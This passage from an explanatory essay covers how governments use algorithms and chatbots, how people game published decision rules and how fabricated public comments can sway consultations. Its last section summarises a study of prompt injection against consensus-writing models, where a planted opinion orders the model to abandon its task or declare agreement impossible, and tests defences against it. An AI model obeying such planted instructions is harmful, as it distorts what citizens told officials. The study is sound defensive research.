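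Language models have also had difficulty with a task much like the city's. *Street-Level AI* (2025) tested them on ranking households for homelessness services. When the files contained no explicit estimate of risk, two runs of the same model could produce markedly different rankings. The models were also poor at predicting which households caseworkers had helped. A city might therefore still need a separate system to predict risk, and would then have to choose that system's targets and data.

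### Ministers and legislatures that use chatbots

Politicians and officials already consult language models, but the public seldom learns what they ask. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* collects evidence from Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often uses chatbots for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. He asks for two or three more ideas, thinks about the reply and tries again, usually four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts under freedom of information law, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister.

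Chancellor Friedrich Merz has said that he tried an AI tool on a law about pensions for people who keep working, and that its suggestions were astonishing "even down to specific wording". In the United Kingdom, New Scientist obtained seven questions that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had asked ChatGPT. They were fairly simple, such as which podcasts he should appear on and why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The government rejected later requests for longer lists of prompts as "vexatious".

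Use by less senior officials probably matters more because there is much more of it. Redbox, a chatbot the British government built for its staff, had more than 6,000 users and received 30,000 messages a week in the summer of 2025. The government was closing it by October, partly because many departments could use Microsoft's Copilot for free.

Legislatures mostly use AI for work that supports drafting, according to *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Italy's Chamber of Deputies has backed a project that summarises amendments and checks bills against drafting standards. New Zealand's drafting office has tested AI on first drafts of the notes that explain each clause. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies is giving staff an internal chatbot and easier access to commercial ones.

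A lawyer at the US Department of Transportation said the government plans to use Google's Gemini to speed up deregulation, including by drafting the supporting text for new rules. Agencies use that text to explain why they chose one aim over another. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warns that courts could strike down rules if agencies use AI to skip required procedures.

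None of these cases shows a government letting a chatbot settle a trade-off. AlgorithmWatch mentions the American tariffs of April 2025, whose apparent formula matched several chatbots' answers to questions about trade deficits, but it says nobody can prove a connection.

A chatbot can still affect a decision by presenting one side as better supported. AlgorithmWatch had a model reply to two emails about AI regulation that both requested an evidence-based answer. The reply to the office of Saskia Esken, a centre-left politician, presented the evidence as favouring strong regulation, while the reply to Merz's office presented it as favouring caution. Both replies stated medium confidence. The emails also expressed opposite concerns, so the test doesn't show that the politicians' names alone caused the difference. AlgorithmWatch also found other cases where similar changes had no effect. But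 a minister who received only one of these replies would have had no way to know about the other.

Advice from a language model can change what people decide. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán describe experiments by Fisher and colleagues in which people divided a budget before and after talking to a chatbot with a political slant. The participants' budgets moved towards the chatbot's position, even when it conflicted with their own politics.

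### What a council can no longer vote on

Human officials have hidden weights too. A judge can't say exactly how much a child's schooling counts against the child's wishes, and two judges may weigh them differently. A language model is easier to examine in one respect, because a researcher can give it the same case a thousand times and change one fact each time, which nobody can do with a judge.

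But a judge's decisions can be corrected in ways that a model's can't, at least by default. The losing parent can appeal, and if a higher court rules that the judge gave schooling too much weight, later judges have to follow that ruling. If a city tells its model to give waiting time less weight, the correction may not carry over to a differently worded file. The city also can't be sure that the reasons in the model's reply describe what produced its choice.

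Errors are more serious at scale because one model can repeat the same mistake in every file, whereas fifty caseworkers with different views will make different mistakes, some of which cancel out. Many governments may also buy the same model. Joanna Bryson, an AI ethicist quoted by Stokel-Walker, warns that sudden changes to a model could change decisions that depend on it. A supplier could therefore change a city's housing policy through a routine update, and the council might never find out.

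A tenants' association can read the weight a formula gives to waiting time and campaign to change it. If the council uses a language model instead, it can vote on the instructions and the supplier, but it won't know from either what weight waiting time will get. It could estimate the weight by repeated testing and publish the estimate for debate, but the debate would then be about a number, as it is with a formula.

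The city can keep some of the flexibility without giving up the vote. It could use a language model to read the letters and record whether a relative looks after the children every day, then apply a published number of points. Staff could check the model's reading against the letter, which they can't do with a hidden weight. This would add the missing aim to the housing formula, but it would still fail families whose circumstances fit none of the published categories, and the council would have to decide how many points a relative's help should earn.

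## How do people and firms alter the records a system decides from?

A council that publishes how it awards housing points also shows families how to get more of them. A family can spend a week in a shelter, or ask a grandmother to sign a letter saying she collects the children from school. Computer scientists use the term *strategic classification* for the problem of choosing a decision rule when the people it applies to can learn it and respond to it.

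### A game in two moves

Strategic classification treats the decision as a game. The agency moves first by announcing a rule and committing to it. Each applicant then decides whether changing her record is worth the effort or expense. The agency should therefore predict how applicants would respond to each possible rule and choose the one that gives the best decisions after they have responded.

Suppose a benefit is worth 100 to everyone who applies, and an agency wants to give it to people who score 50 or more on a measure of need. It sets the pass mark at 50. Applicants can raise their scores without becoming any needier, but each extra point costs them 5 in fees, time and trouble. An applicant who starts at 30 needs 20 more points, which cost 100, so the benefit just covers her expenses. Anyone who starts at 30 or more therefore gets in. For a pass mark m, a benefit worth B and a cost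 of c per point, the lowest starting score that gets in is

m − B/c

The agency can correct for this by raising the mark to 70. Applicants will still add at most 20 points, so the new mark keeps out everyone who starts below 50, as the agency intended. But an honest applicant at 50, who could have passed the original test, must now either spend 100 inflating her score to get a benefit worth 100 or go without the benefit.

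The correction fails if some applicants pay less per point than others, because no single pass mark works for both groups. An applicant with a good adviser might pay only 2.5 a point. He can then afford 40 extra points and still get in with a starting score of 30, while someone who starts at 45 and pays 5 a point does not. A pass mark of 90 would keep out the applicant with the adviser, but applicants who pay 5 a point would then have to start at 70.

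If the score measured job skills, the agency would want people to raise it by taking a course that taught them something. Problems arise when people can gain points without changing anything the agency cares about.

Real decision rules often use many variables, which makes it much harder to find the best rule when people change their records in response. Hardt and colleagues showed in 2016 that, in general, no known method can find a nearly ideal rule in a practical time as the problem grows. They also found an efficient method that works when the difficulty or expense of changing records takes certain forms, according to Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. Either way, the agency has to know how difficult or expensive it is for people to change their records, and few agencies have tried to find out.

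### Heart pumps and priority for a transplant

Gaming can be hard to tell from good practice. On 18 October 2018 the United States changed its rules for allocating donor hearts. Most candidates had been in the highest of three priority groups, so the groups did little to identify the most urgent cases. *Outcomes of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation following the 2018 adult heart allocation policy* explains that the new rules put more emphasis on the type of mechanical device supporting a patient's heart and how long the patient had needed it. Stable patients who could go home with a long-term implanted pump moved down the list, and patients on temporary devices moved up.

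One of those temporary devices is the balloon pump, which doctors usually insert through an artery in the thigh. *Special Considerations for Advanced Heart Failure Surgeries* describes it as cheap and easy to insert, but it provides only about half a litre of blood flow a minute. ECMO, a machine that supports both the heart and the lungs, can provide up to 10 litres. In the pass-mark game, a balloon pump is an inexpensive way to gain points.

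*Bridging Over Troubled Waters* reports that the use of balloon pumps for patients waiting for a heart transplant rose by more than 300 per cent after the change. The review links the rise to the pump's ease of use and to a belief that patients can stay on it for some time, and also mentions suggestions that bias among doctors contributed.

*Impact of the new heart allocation policy on patients with restrictive, hypertrophic and congenital heart disease* reports that most of these patients were in the fourth tier of urgency when they joined the list, but tended to be in the second by the time of their transplant. They seem to have moved up because doctors gave them balloon pumps, not through the exceptions that the rules allow for their diseases. Critics had warned that the new criteria relied heavily on treatments that generally do not help such patients.

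These findings don't prove that doctors put their own patients ahead of sicker ones. The policy was meant to favour urgent cases, so an increase in transplants among patients on temporary devices was expected. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival amongst non-extracorporeal membrane oxygenation high-urgency heart recipients* found that fewer high-urgency candidates died or deteriorated while waiting after the change, and that three-year survival stayed about the same. Waiting times also fell for the patients with less common heart diseases. A temporary pump also makes more medical sense if a heart is likely to arrive soon. The rise in balloon pumps is good evidence that the rule affected treatment, but it doesn't show how many patients would have been better off with another device.

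An auditor who visited these patients would find a real pump in each of them. If a transplant team reported a pump it had never inserted, or altered a blood-pressure reading to meet the criteria, the auditor could expose the false record. Inspections therefore work well against falsification but do little about gaming. To reduce gaming, the agency would have to change the rule, for example by giving more weight to signs of illness that don't depend on which device doctors choose.

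### Falsified poverty scores in Colombia

In Colombia, households qualified for social programmes, including health insurance, if their poverty score was low enough. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that the number of household interviews rose around local elections, which suggests that politicians timed them to win votes. They also found that, after local officials obtained the algorithm that calculated the score, some households' scores were lowered so that they qualified.

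The second kind left a clear statistical trace. If about 1,000 families have each possible score near the limit, and officials move half the families that are one point over the limit down a point, 1,500 families will have the highest qualifying score and only 500 the score just above it. Poverty doesn't normally change so abruptly at a number the government chose. Camacho and Conover found such a drop exactly at the limit, and it appeared when officials received the algorithm. In the published version, Camacho and Conover (2011) report that the drop was larger where elections for mayor were more competitive.

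*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites Camacho and Conover's estimate that the manipulation corresponded to 7 per cent of the national health and social security budget.

Households may also have changed their circumstances. Camacho and Conover mention anecdotal evidence that people hid or moved their assets, and even borrowed and lent children. Borrowing a child falls somewhere between gaming and falsification, because the interviewer correctly records a child who is in the house, but the record misrepresents the family. People can also lie. Björkegren and colleagues describe research by Banerjee and colleagues in Indonesia, where adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16 per cent in a later survey.

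The Colombian case is especially relevant to delegation because the people who altered the scores seem to have been officials or people with access to them. A government may adopt a formula to limit favouritism by local officials, but if those officials also enter or check the data, they can see from the formula which number to change. An AI system that later reads the score will treat it as a fact about the household unless someone compares it with independent information.

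### Measuring the cost of gaming in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested whether an agency could publish its rule and still make accurate decisions. They ran the test in Kenya, where many people borrow small sums through apps that judge applicants by how they use their phones. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so their app instead paid people based on what it predicted about them, such as their income.

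The experiment involved 1,557 smartphone owners who could travel to a research centre in Nairobi. The app recorded more than 1,000 measures of their phone use, such as calls, texts and battery charging. Each week it offered participants a "challenge", which the researchers assigned at random.

In control weeks, participants received the same payment however they used their phones, which showed the researchers their normal behaviour. In other weeks, the app paid for one particular action, for example 3 Kenyan shillings for each text sent after 6 p.m. The researchers could then see how much people changed their behaviour for a given reward. They assumed that d extra actions cost a person

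½ × c × d²

so each further action is more trouble than the last. A person who receives β for each action will continue until the next one costs as much as it pays, which happens when

d = β / c

A large response to a small reward therefore implies a low c. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026, online appendix) estimates c at about 0.035 cents for sending a text and 0.48 cents for making a call. By these estimates, a reward of one cent per action would produce about 29 extra texts a week but only two extra calls. People found it harder to change how many calls they received than how many they made. Participants who considered themselves good with technology found it easier to change their behaviour.

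Gaming does not harm such a rule if everyone responds equally. If a reward leads each person to make exactly two extra calls, the agency can subtract two from everyone's total. But if one person makes two extra calls and another makes ten, the agency cannot tell whether the second person is a better candidate or just better at gaming. The researchers' method therefore gives less weight to behaviour that some people can easily change, even if that behaviour predicted well before anyone had a reason to change it.

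In the rules for predicting income, a standard method deducted about half a shilling from a person's payment for each text sent and added about two-thirds of a shilling for each call made. The new method deducted only a tenth of a shilling for each text, plus a small amount for evening texts, but still added more than half a shilling for each call. It gave texts little weight because people could easily send fewer of them.

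In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they had a certain characteristic, such as a high income. Some learned only what the app was trying to guess. Others saw the complete formula and could use sliders to see their payment for any number of calls or texts. Showing people the formula reduced the performance of the standard rules by 23 per cent. The loss for the researchers' own method was about 8 per cent in their 2020 draft and 9.3 per cent in the October 2025 version.

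The size of the advantage is uncertain. In the later version, the standard error of the estimated loss, which is how far the estimate might be off by chance, is 5.9 percentage points for the standard rules and 4.2 for the new ones. The true loss under the new method could therefore plausibly be from about 1 to 18 per cent. The evidence that the new method reduced the loss is stronger, since the estimated reduction of 59 per cent is more than three times its standard error.

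The conditions also differed from those a housing office would face. Average weekly payments were about the size of a typical digital loan at the time ($4.80), so nobody had a reason to hire an adviser or change their life to do well, as many people would for a flat. But the sliders made gaming easier than usual. The app also recorded what people did with their phones instead of asking them, so the experiment tested gaming and showed little about forged documents.

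An agency might not need such an elaborate experiment to measure costs. The 2026 appendix describes a survey that asked people how they would respond to hypothetical rewards. Using their model, the researchers predicted that if the rules were public, payments based on income would typically differ from the correct amounts by $3.88 under the standard rule, $3.64 under a rule using the survey's cost estimates and $3.59 under one using the experiment's. But all three rules had almost the same error when predicting intelligence, so measuring costs isn't always worthwhile.

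### Traps for a central bank

Unlike the agency in the two-move game, a central bank often can't commit to its rule, which gives traders an opportunity to move first. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's annual Jackson Hole meeting, Brunnermeier (2026) argues that traders who know how a central bank will respond can set traps for it.

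Suppose inflation is high, and the central bank values the benefit of raising interest rates at 10 units. If traders have borrowed little, higher rates will do 2 units of damage to the financial system, so the bank will raise them. If traders have borrowed heavily, the damage will be 30 units and the bank will leave rates alone. Traders who profit from low rates therefore have a reason to borrow heavily. The danger they create is real, so they don't have to falsify anything. The bank could announce that it will raise rates whatever happens, but traders know it won't want to once they have borrowed heavily.

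Emergency lending is vulnerable in the same way. If traders expect the central bank to rescue a market in trouble, they can take risks that pay off in good years and leave the public with the losses in bad ones. Brunnermeier points out that governments and central banks intervened in 2008 and again after Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest automatic lending, but if the threshold were published, traders would also know exactly how much trouble they had to cause to trigger it. The collateral rules the two recommend would have to prevent traders from profiting by doing so.

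Brunnermeier thinks AI could make these traps much harder to avoid. A trading system can learn from every speech, set of minutes and decision that a central bank has published, while the bank may be unable to understand the trading system's strategy. He calls this "asymmetric understanding" and compares it to a 2016 game of Go between Lee Sedol, a champion player, and the AI system AlphaGo. Professional commentators thought AlphaGo's 37th move was a mistake and only later understood its value. A central bank might likewise recognise a trap only after it had no choice but to lend.

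He therefore advises central banks to consider planning for the worst case. Under this approach, known as *max-min*, a decision-maker finds the worst result that each policy could produce and picks the policy whose worst result is least bad. The values in this example are invented:

| Policy | Traders behave as expected | Traders set a trap |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed rule | 10 | −40 |
| Simple, strict rule | 4 | −5 |

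Max-min selects the simple rule because its worst outcome, −5, is better than the detailed rule's −40. The simple rule gives up six units of benefit whenever nobody sets a trap, so the detailed rule would do better on average if the chance of a trap were below about 15 per cent. Max-min is most useful when nobody can estimate that chance, but it still requires a list of what could go wrong. Brunnermeier acknowledges that a bank couldn't apply the method directly if it had no idea what AI traders might do. He also accepts that simple rules penalise good risks along with bad ones, and calls such rules a retreat.

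His paper is openly speculative. It focuses on a scenario he wants authorities to prepare for, though he thinks AI's benefits will probably outweigh its risks. Saphir, who covered the August 2026 meeting for Reuters, reported that central bankers there were more concerned with more immediate problems. Susan Collins, president of the Boston Fed, thought papers presenting such stark alternatives could help the discussion.

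The economist Raghuram Rajan was more sceptical in his reply, *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*. He asks whether the real contest will be between humans and AI or between humans with AI on both sides. He argues that differences between AI systems make it harder for them to coordinate, and that regulators can already limit risks they don't fully understand, such as by making banks hold capital and traders post collateral. He thinks the proposed policy changes need more experience and debate. His objections weaken the claim that AI will give traders a decisive advantage, but they don't remove the basic trap, which existed before AI and depends on the central bank's inability to commit.

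### Does it help to keep the rule secret?

In the Kenyan results, publishing a standard rule made its decisions much worse, which suggests a reason to keep rules secret. But a secret rule protects an agency only if the people with most to gain can't work it out. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a digital lender's approvals for several months. Once he had worked out the lender's algorithm, he took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

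Secrecy can also favour large firms over small ones. Engstrom and Ho (2019), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, describe software that the US Securities and Exchange Commission developed to identify investment advisers who may be breaking the law. The software reads advisers' disclosure forms and classifies each adviser as high, medium or low risk. A major investment bank may employ people who can reverse-engineer such software and help the bank avoid attention, while a small firm probably can't. Engstrom and Ho warn that the government and the firms could then spend more and more on outwitting each other without improving enforcement, but they don't document a case of this.

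Agencies that keep their rules secret often retrain them regularly to keep up with changes in behaviour. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this retraining with three types of behaviour, one of which predicted the right decision well but was easy to change. They made gaming ten times easier for half the population than for the other half. The table shows the squared error in the resulting decisions.

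| Rule | Error on the data it learned from | Error after people responded |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| After one retraining | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| After two retrainings | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| After 1,000 retrainings | 0.32 | 8,401 |
| Rule that anticipates gaming | 7.27 | 6.86 |

The standard rule gave the easily changed behaviour a lot of weight, so people changed it. The behaviour then no longer predicted anything, and retraining reduced its weight almost to zero. People stopped changing it, it became informative again, and the next retraining restored its weight. At each stage the rule looked accurate on past data and then failed. The researchers chose the simulation's numbers to show how bad the problem can get, and in some other cases retraining settles on a stable rule. The simulation is still a good reason not to judge a rule only by its accuracy on the data that trained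 it.

Brunnermeier expects AI systems to discover any regular pattern in a central bank's decisions, published or not, which makes secrecy look even less promising. This would end the practice of "constructive ambiguity", in which central banks were deliberately vague about whom they would rescue. He still sees a case for revealing less, because predictability helps traders set traps, but he thinks only true randomness within announced limits would remain unpredictable.

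The pass-mark example shows how randomness can help. Suppose the agency announces that it will draw the mark at random from between 40 and 80 after everyone has applied, with every mark equally likely. Each extra point in that range then raises an applicant's chance of success by 2.5 percentage points, which is worth 2.5 on average if the benefit is worth 100. An applicant who pays 5 a point to inflate her score would lose on average, and the man who pays 2.5 would only break even. The procedure isn't fully strategyproof, because someone who paid only 1 a point would still gain by inflating their score.

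The random mark saves honest applicants from spending money on gaming, but it also causes some wrong decisions. An applicant whose true score is 50 has only a one in four chance of getting the benefit, and one whose true score is 45 has a one in eight chance, although the agency didn't want to admit him. People may find this hard to accept when the benefit is a home. A partial lottery, like the one Wang and colleagues suggest for scarce benefits, involves a similar trade-off.

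Random inspections are easier to defend, and they work especially against falsification. Suppose a forged letter costs nothing and wins a benefit worth 100. If inspectors check 5 per cent of files at random and always recognise a forgery, a fine of more than 1,900 means that forgers lose money on average. If they check 20 per cent, a fine of more than 400 is enough. Poor families couldn't pay either fine, so a housing office would have to rely more on frequent checks and on withdrawing the benefit. The office can publish the inspection rate, because nobody will know which files inspectors will choose.

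Random checks also provide better training data. Engstrom and Ho note that the US tax authority's random audits give its software a representative sample of tax returns from which to learn what non-compliance looks like. The securities regulator has no such sample, so its software may mostly learn where investigators looked in the past.

The case for publishing the rule is strong when a system allocates benefits such as housing. Applicants need to know the criteria before they can correct mistakes in their files, and voters need to see the weights before they can challenge them. European data protection law also requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions. Secrecy is easier to justify for software that selects firms for inspection, because an honest firm can obey the law without knowing which phrases in a form make it more likely to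 be selected.

An agency that publishes its rule can reduce gaming by giving more weight to facts that people can't easily change. But these facts also tend to stay the same when people's needs change, a drawback that accuracy figures don't measure. For example, birthplace and parents' ages are almost impossible to game, but they don't change when a family loses its home.

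## Can fabricated public comments steer a system that reads them?

Many governments invite public comments before they change a rule, and some now use language models to read them. Almost anyone can send a comment, often without proving who they are. A comment is also harder to verify than a family's housing application. An inspector can compare the application with a tax record or a shelter's register, but a comment mostly reports what its writer thinks.

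### What a consultation can tell a decision-maker

Suppose a city proposes to charge for parking near a hospital. Some commenters will argue that the charge is hardest on patients who come every week. Others will supply facts the city lacks, such as that the last bus leaves before the evening shift ends. The comments also show how strongly people feel, since someone who spends an hour on a letter presumably cares about the outcome.

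An argument's merit doesn't depend on who makes it. If a lobbyist's software points out that weekly patients will pay the most, the city should take this as seriously as if a patient had written it. Invented personal testimony is a greater danger because it is harder to check. The city can look up the bus timetable, but it can't easily verify a nurse's statement that the charge would force her to quit.

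Strength of feeling is the easiest thing to fake in public comments, because the evidence for it is the number of letters and the effort put into them. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator quoted in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, says that public engagement relies on opinions taking some effort to express, and that AI can reduce that effort to zero.

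Officials in the United Kingdom can't ignore the comments, because courts require decision-makers to take the results of a consultation into account conscientiously. According to The Consultation Institute's *AI in consultation analysis*, a summary that misrepresents what people wrote may fail this test even if it looks thorough. The institute sells training on the subject, but the legal requirement is well established.

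### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against two rules on gas furnaces and water heaters. As Takemura explains in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, the rules would have charged manufacturers $50 to $500 for each gas appliance rather than banning the appliances. They also set targets for heat pumps and similar electric appliances to reach 30 per cent of sales by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2036. The district expected the rules to save about 2,500 lives and $25 billion in health costs.

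Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, while most agenda items attract fewer than ten. Public records linked the comments to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for grassroots campaigns, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026). Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign.

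Several of the emails came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people, and one thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders to ask whether they knew about the comments. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a letter and three said they knew nothing about it.

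Three denials are a good reason to investigate, but we can infer little from them about how many letters were unauthorised. Even if the five people were a random sample, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the unauthorised share would run from about 15 to 95 per cent. The sample was not random, because people chose whether to reply, and those who had never sent a letter may have been more likely to do so. The district said it could not draw a definite conclusion.

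After the Los Angeles Times published the story, Chazz Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive, told the paper that AI had not written the letters in this campaign, although his company offers AI tools that other campaigns use. He suggested that the three people might have forgotten, and declined to explain how the comments were produced, citing confidentiality agreements. He had previously said that the company contacted more than half a million people in the region. If about 4 per cent of them had agreed to send a letter, that would account for the total. His explanation is therefore possible, but he has not published records that would confirm it.

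AI may therefore have written none of the letters in the most prominent case of an AI-driven flood of comments. It matters more to the district whether the people named in the letters agreed to send them.

Human board members made the decision, and nobody has shown that the comments changed any of their votes. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly had an influence. Klink said in a sponsored article that the platform made "the ultimate difference", but he had a commercial interest in saying so. The Government Technology headline *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* goes further than the evidence in the article, which also describes other pressures on the board. A federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances, and a court had struck down a gas ban in Berkeley. About 250 people joined the board's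 meeting, and many of the opponents there were worried about cost. Klink also said that almost 40 local governments had opposed the rules.

Sierra Club's *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* (2026) reports that environmental and health groups asked for a criminal inquiry. The following month, 22 state and local officials made a similar request to the attorney general and four district attorneys, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). Takemura reported in March that no formal investigation had begun. An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), was still calling for one on 1 April.

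The evidence of forgery is stronger in the San Francisco Bay Area, where ten people told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had not sent the comments submitted in their names. These comments also opposed clean air rules, but came through another platform, Speak4. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that Speak4 sent at least 85 letters and was paid by the Bay Area Council, a business group. Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, but Takemura dates the comments to 2025, so this payment is weak evidence that Chevron funded them.

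### What California's new law covers

Cabaldon responded with SB 1159, a bill specifying that AI systems are not a "person" or "member of the public" under the state's laws on open meetings and public records. Agencies could therefore disregard comments from AI systems. The final votes were 74–0 in the Assembly and 37–0 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) lists the bill as law from 30 September 2026.

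Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, argued that the bill would make it harder to take part without doing much about fraud. An amendment proposed in the California State Assembly's analysis would protect people who use AI to help write their own comments. This matters because someone who struggles with written English may use a chatbot to express her own view.

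But an agency can't determine from the law whether a person or a machine sent a particular letter, or whether a resident agreed to a letter that a company sent in her name. The question of the resident's agreement is the main one in both Californian cases.

### Fake comments before language models

Fraud on a much larger scale took place before modern chatbots existed. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on repealing net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. It received more than 22 million comments, and the New York attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry accounted for about 8.5 million comments supporting repeal. A single college student used software to submit about 7.7 million opposing it, under invented names.

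People can therefore fake a large number of comments without language models, but the models make the fakes harder to recognise because they can word every letter differently and add plausible personal details. An official can see that somebody organised 10,000 copies of one letter, but differently worded letters look as if each writer decided independently to send one.

### Software that sorts the responses

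The British government runs around 600 consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI, a team that builds software for the civil service, has built a tool called Consult to help analyse the responses. Consult looks for common themes in the responses to each question, and officials edit and approve the list. Language models then assign one or more of the approved themes to each response. A dashboard shows how often each theme appears and lets officials read the original text.

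The team measures how well Consult matches human reviewers with an *F1 score*, which runs from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer also chose, and recall is the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult found. If the reviewer chooses "cost" and "health" but Consult finds only "cost", precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and the score is 0.67.

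The scores for three live exercises come from *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* and Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025):

| Subject | Consult compared with a reviewer | Two reviewers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures in Scotland | 0.76 | Not measured |
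| Water industry | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 0.816 | 0.710 |

In the benefits consultation, reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73 per cent of responses, while two reviewers gave identical themes 65 per cent of the time. The tool worked about equally well for people with and without a disability. When reviewers made changes, they added themes almost three times as often as they removed them.

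These results are encouraging, but the comparison between Consult and people favours Consult. Reviewers of the benefits consultation saw its themes and corrected them instead of choosing themes independently. Two people who correct the same draft will often differ more from each other than either does from the draft, so Consult could score higher than the reviewers without being more accurate. Reviewers also spent a median of only 19 seconds on each response, although they took longer over long ones. A better test would compare Consult with people who had not seen its answers.

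Consult had more mixed results on responses from a campaign run through an outside website. In the first round, it scored 0.46 and 0.42 against two reviewers, who scored about 0.48 against each other. In the second round, it scored about 0.86 against a single reviewer. Incubator for AI doesn't explain why the score almost doubled, even though organised responses are where an agency most needs a reliable tool.

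None of these scores measures whether a response is genuine. Suppose 2,000 residents comment on a clean air rule, and each real letter mentions either health, cost or something else. A lobbyist then adds 1,000 fabricated letters about cost:

| Theme | Real letters only | With fabricated letters |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 1,000 (50%) | 1,000 (33%) |
| Cost | 600 (30%) | 1,600 (53%) |

Even a tool with a perfect F1 score would report that cost was the public's main concern. The benefits evaluation treats the order of the themes as more important than the exact numbers, and the fabricated letters have changed that order.

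Human readers might do no better at counting, but they can notice things a theme count leaves out, such as a letter that thanks an official for opposing his own rule. The UK government has said it will use Consult on major consultations without officials reading every response, although they will still review the themes and how the tool sorts responses into them. How much this review protects against a flood of fabricated comments depends on whether anyone reads the underlying responses.

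Other public bodies are using similar tools. The Department for Transport, which runs about 55 consultations a year, built its own with the Alan Turing Institute. In New Zealand, researchers and three ministries tried three language models on consultation responses, according to Victoria University of Wellington's announcement, *Trialling large language models to summarise responses to public consultations*. That announcement gives no accuracy figures.

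The case for using AI tools to process public submissions is strongest when there are too many for anyone to read. RNZ's *How and why artificial intelligence is being used to process your submissions* quotes a defence of the practice, that no member of New Zealand's parliament could read 300,000 submissions. Eddie Clark, a public law lecturer who is critical of the practice, replies that parliament dealt with large numbers of submissions before AI was widely available.

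### Instructions among the opinions

A government could go further and have a language model write a statement of what a group of citizens agrees on. In a British experiment, participants preferred AI-written statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. But a model that reads citizens' opinions may also follow instructions that someone has inserted among them, an attack called prompt injection.

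Gudiño, Contet and colleagues tested this in *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy* (2025), using opinions from the same experiment. Each group had three to six opinions on a question such as whether the UK should ban pesticides to protect bees. The researchers scored each opinion as 1 for agreement, 0 for uncertainty and −1 for disagreement, then averaged the group's scores. A group with two people in favour, two against and one unsure would average zero.

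They then replaced one opinion with an attack and had three models (Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4.1 Nano and Apertus 8B) write consensus statements for both versions. For each pair of statements, they recorded whether the attack had changed the position, which could be agreement, disagreement or uncertainty.

All three models were vulnerable. The position changed most often when the group was evenly divided. In groups that leaned one way, attacks that argued for the opposite side did the most damage. Statements about education and the environment changed more often than those about public spending or infrastructure. Orders to abandon the task or declare agreement impossible tended to work better than emotional appeals or invented statistics, but the effect of each kind of wording varied widely. Gudiño and colleagues report the size of these effects as curves across levels of agreement, not as a single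 success rate.

Part of the change in divided groups may come from replacing one person's view rather than from the malicious instruction. If someone who opposed the policy in the five-person example honestly changed her mind, the average would rise from zero to 0.4, and a faithful summary would also move towards agreement. The study compares each attack with the original opinions, so it doesn't separate the two effects.

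The models also did badly without any attack. Between 56 and 63 per cent of their original statements did not match the group's average position. The test is strict because it counts even a small majority as agreement or disagreement, so a cautious summary of a closely divided group is marked wrong. Gudiño and colleagues excluded these failures before they measured the attacks, so their results apply only to cases where the model's original statement matched the group's average position.

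They tried three defences together:

1. A separate model looked for attacks and deleted any text it suspected.
2. Other software reduced each remaining opinion to a position and a short list of reasons, so that the original wording never reached the model writing the statement.
3. The researchers retrained that model to follow the group's average position.

The detector caught 99.3 per cent of the attacks in the training material and flagged no honest opinions. The first two steps alone gave inconsistent results and sometimes did worse than no defence when the group was divided. Retraining produced most of the improvement. With all three steps, attacks for or against a policy no longer changed the position of groups that held the opposite view, but the defended system still often turned an even split into a clear yes or no.

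The protection also made mistakes when there was no attack. It changed the position in fewer than 20 per cent of cases at most levels of agreement, but in more than half where the group leaned moderately against a policy. Using it would therefore give honest participants less accurate summaries in some cases.

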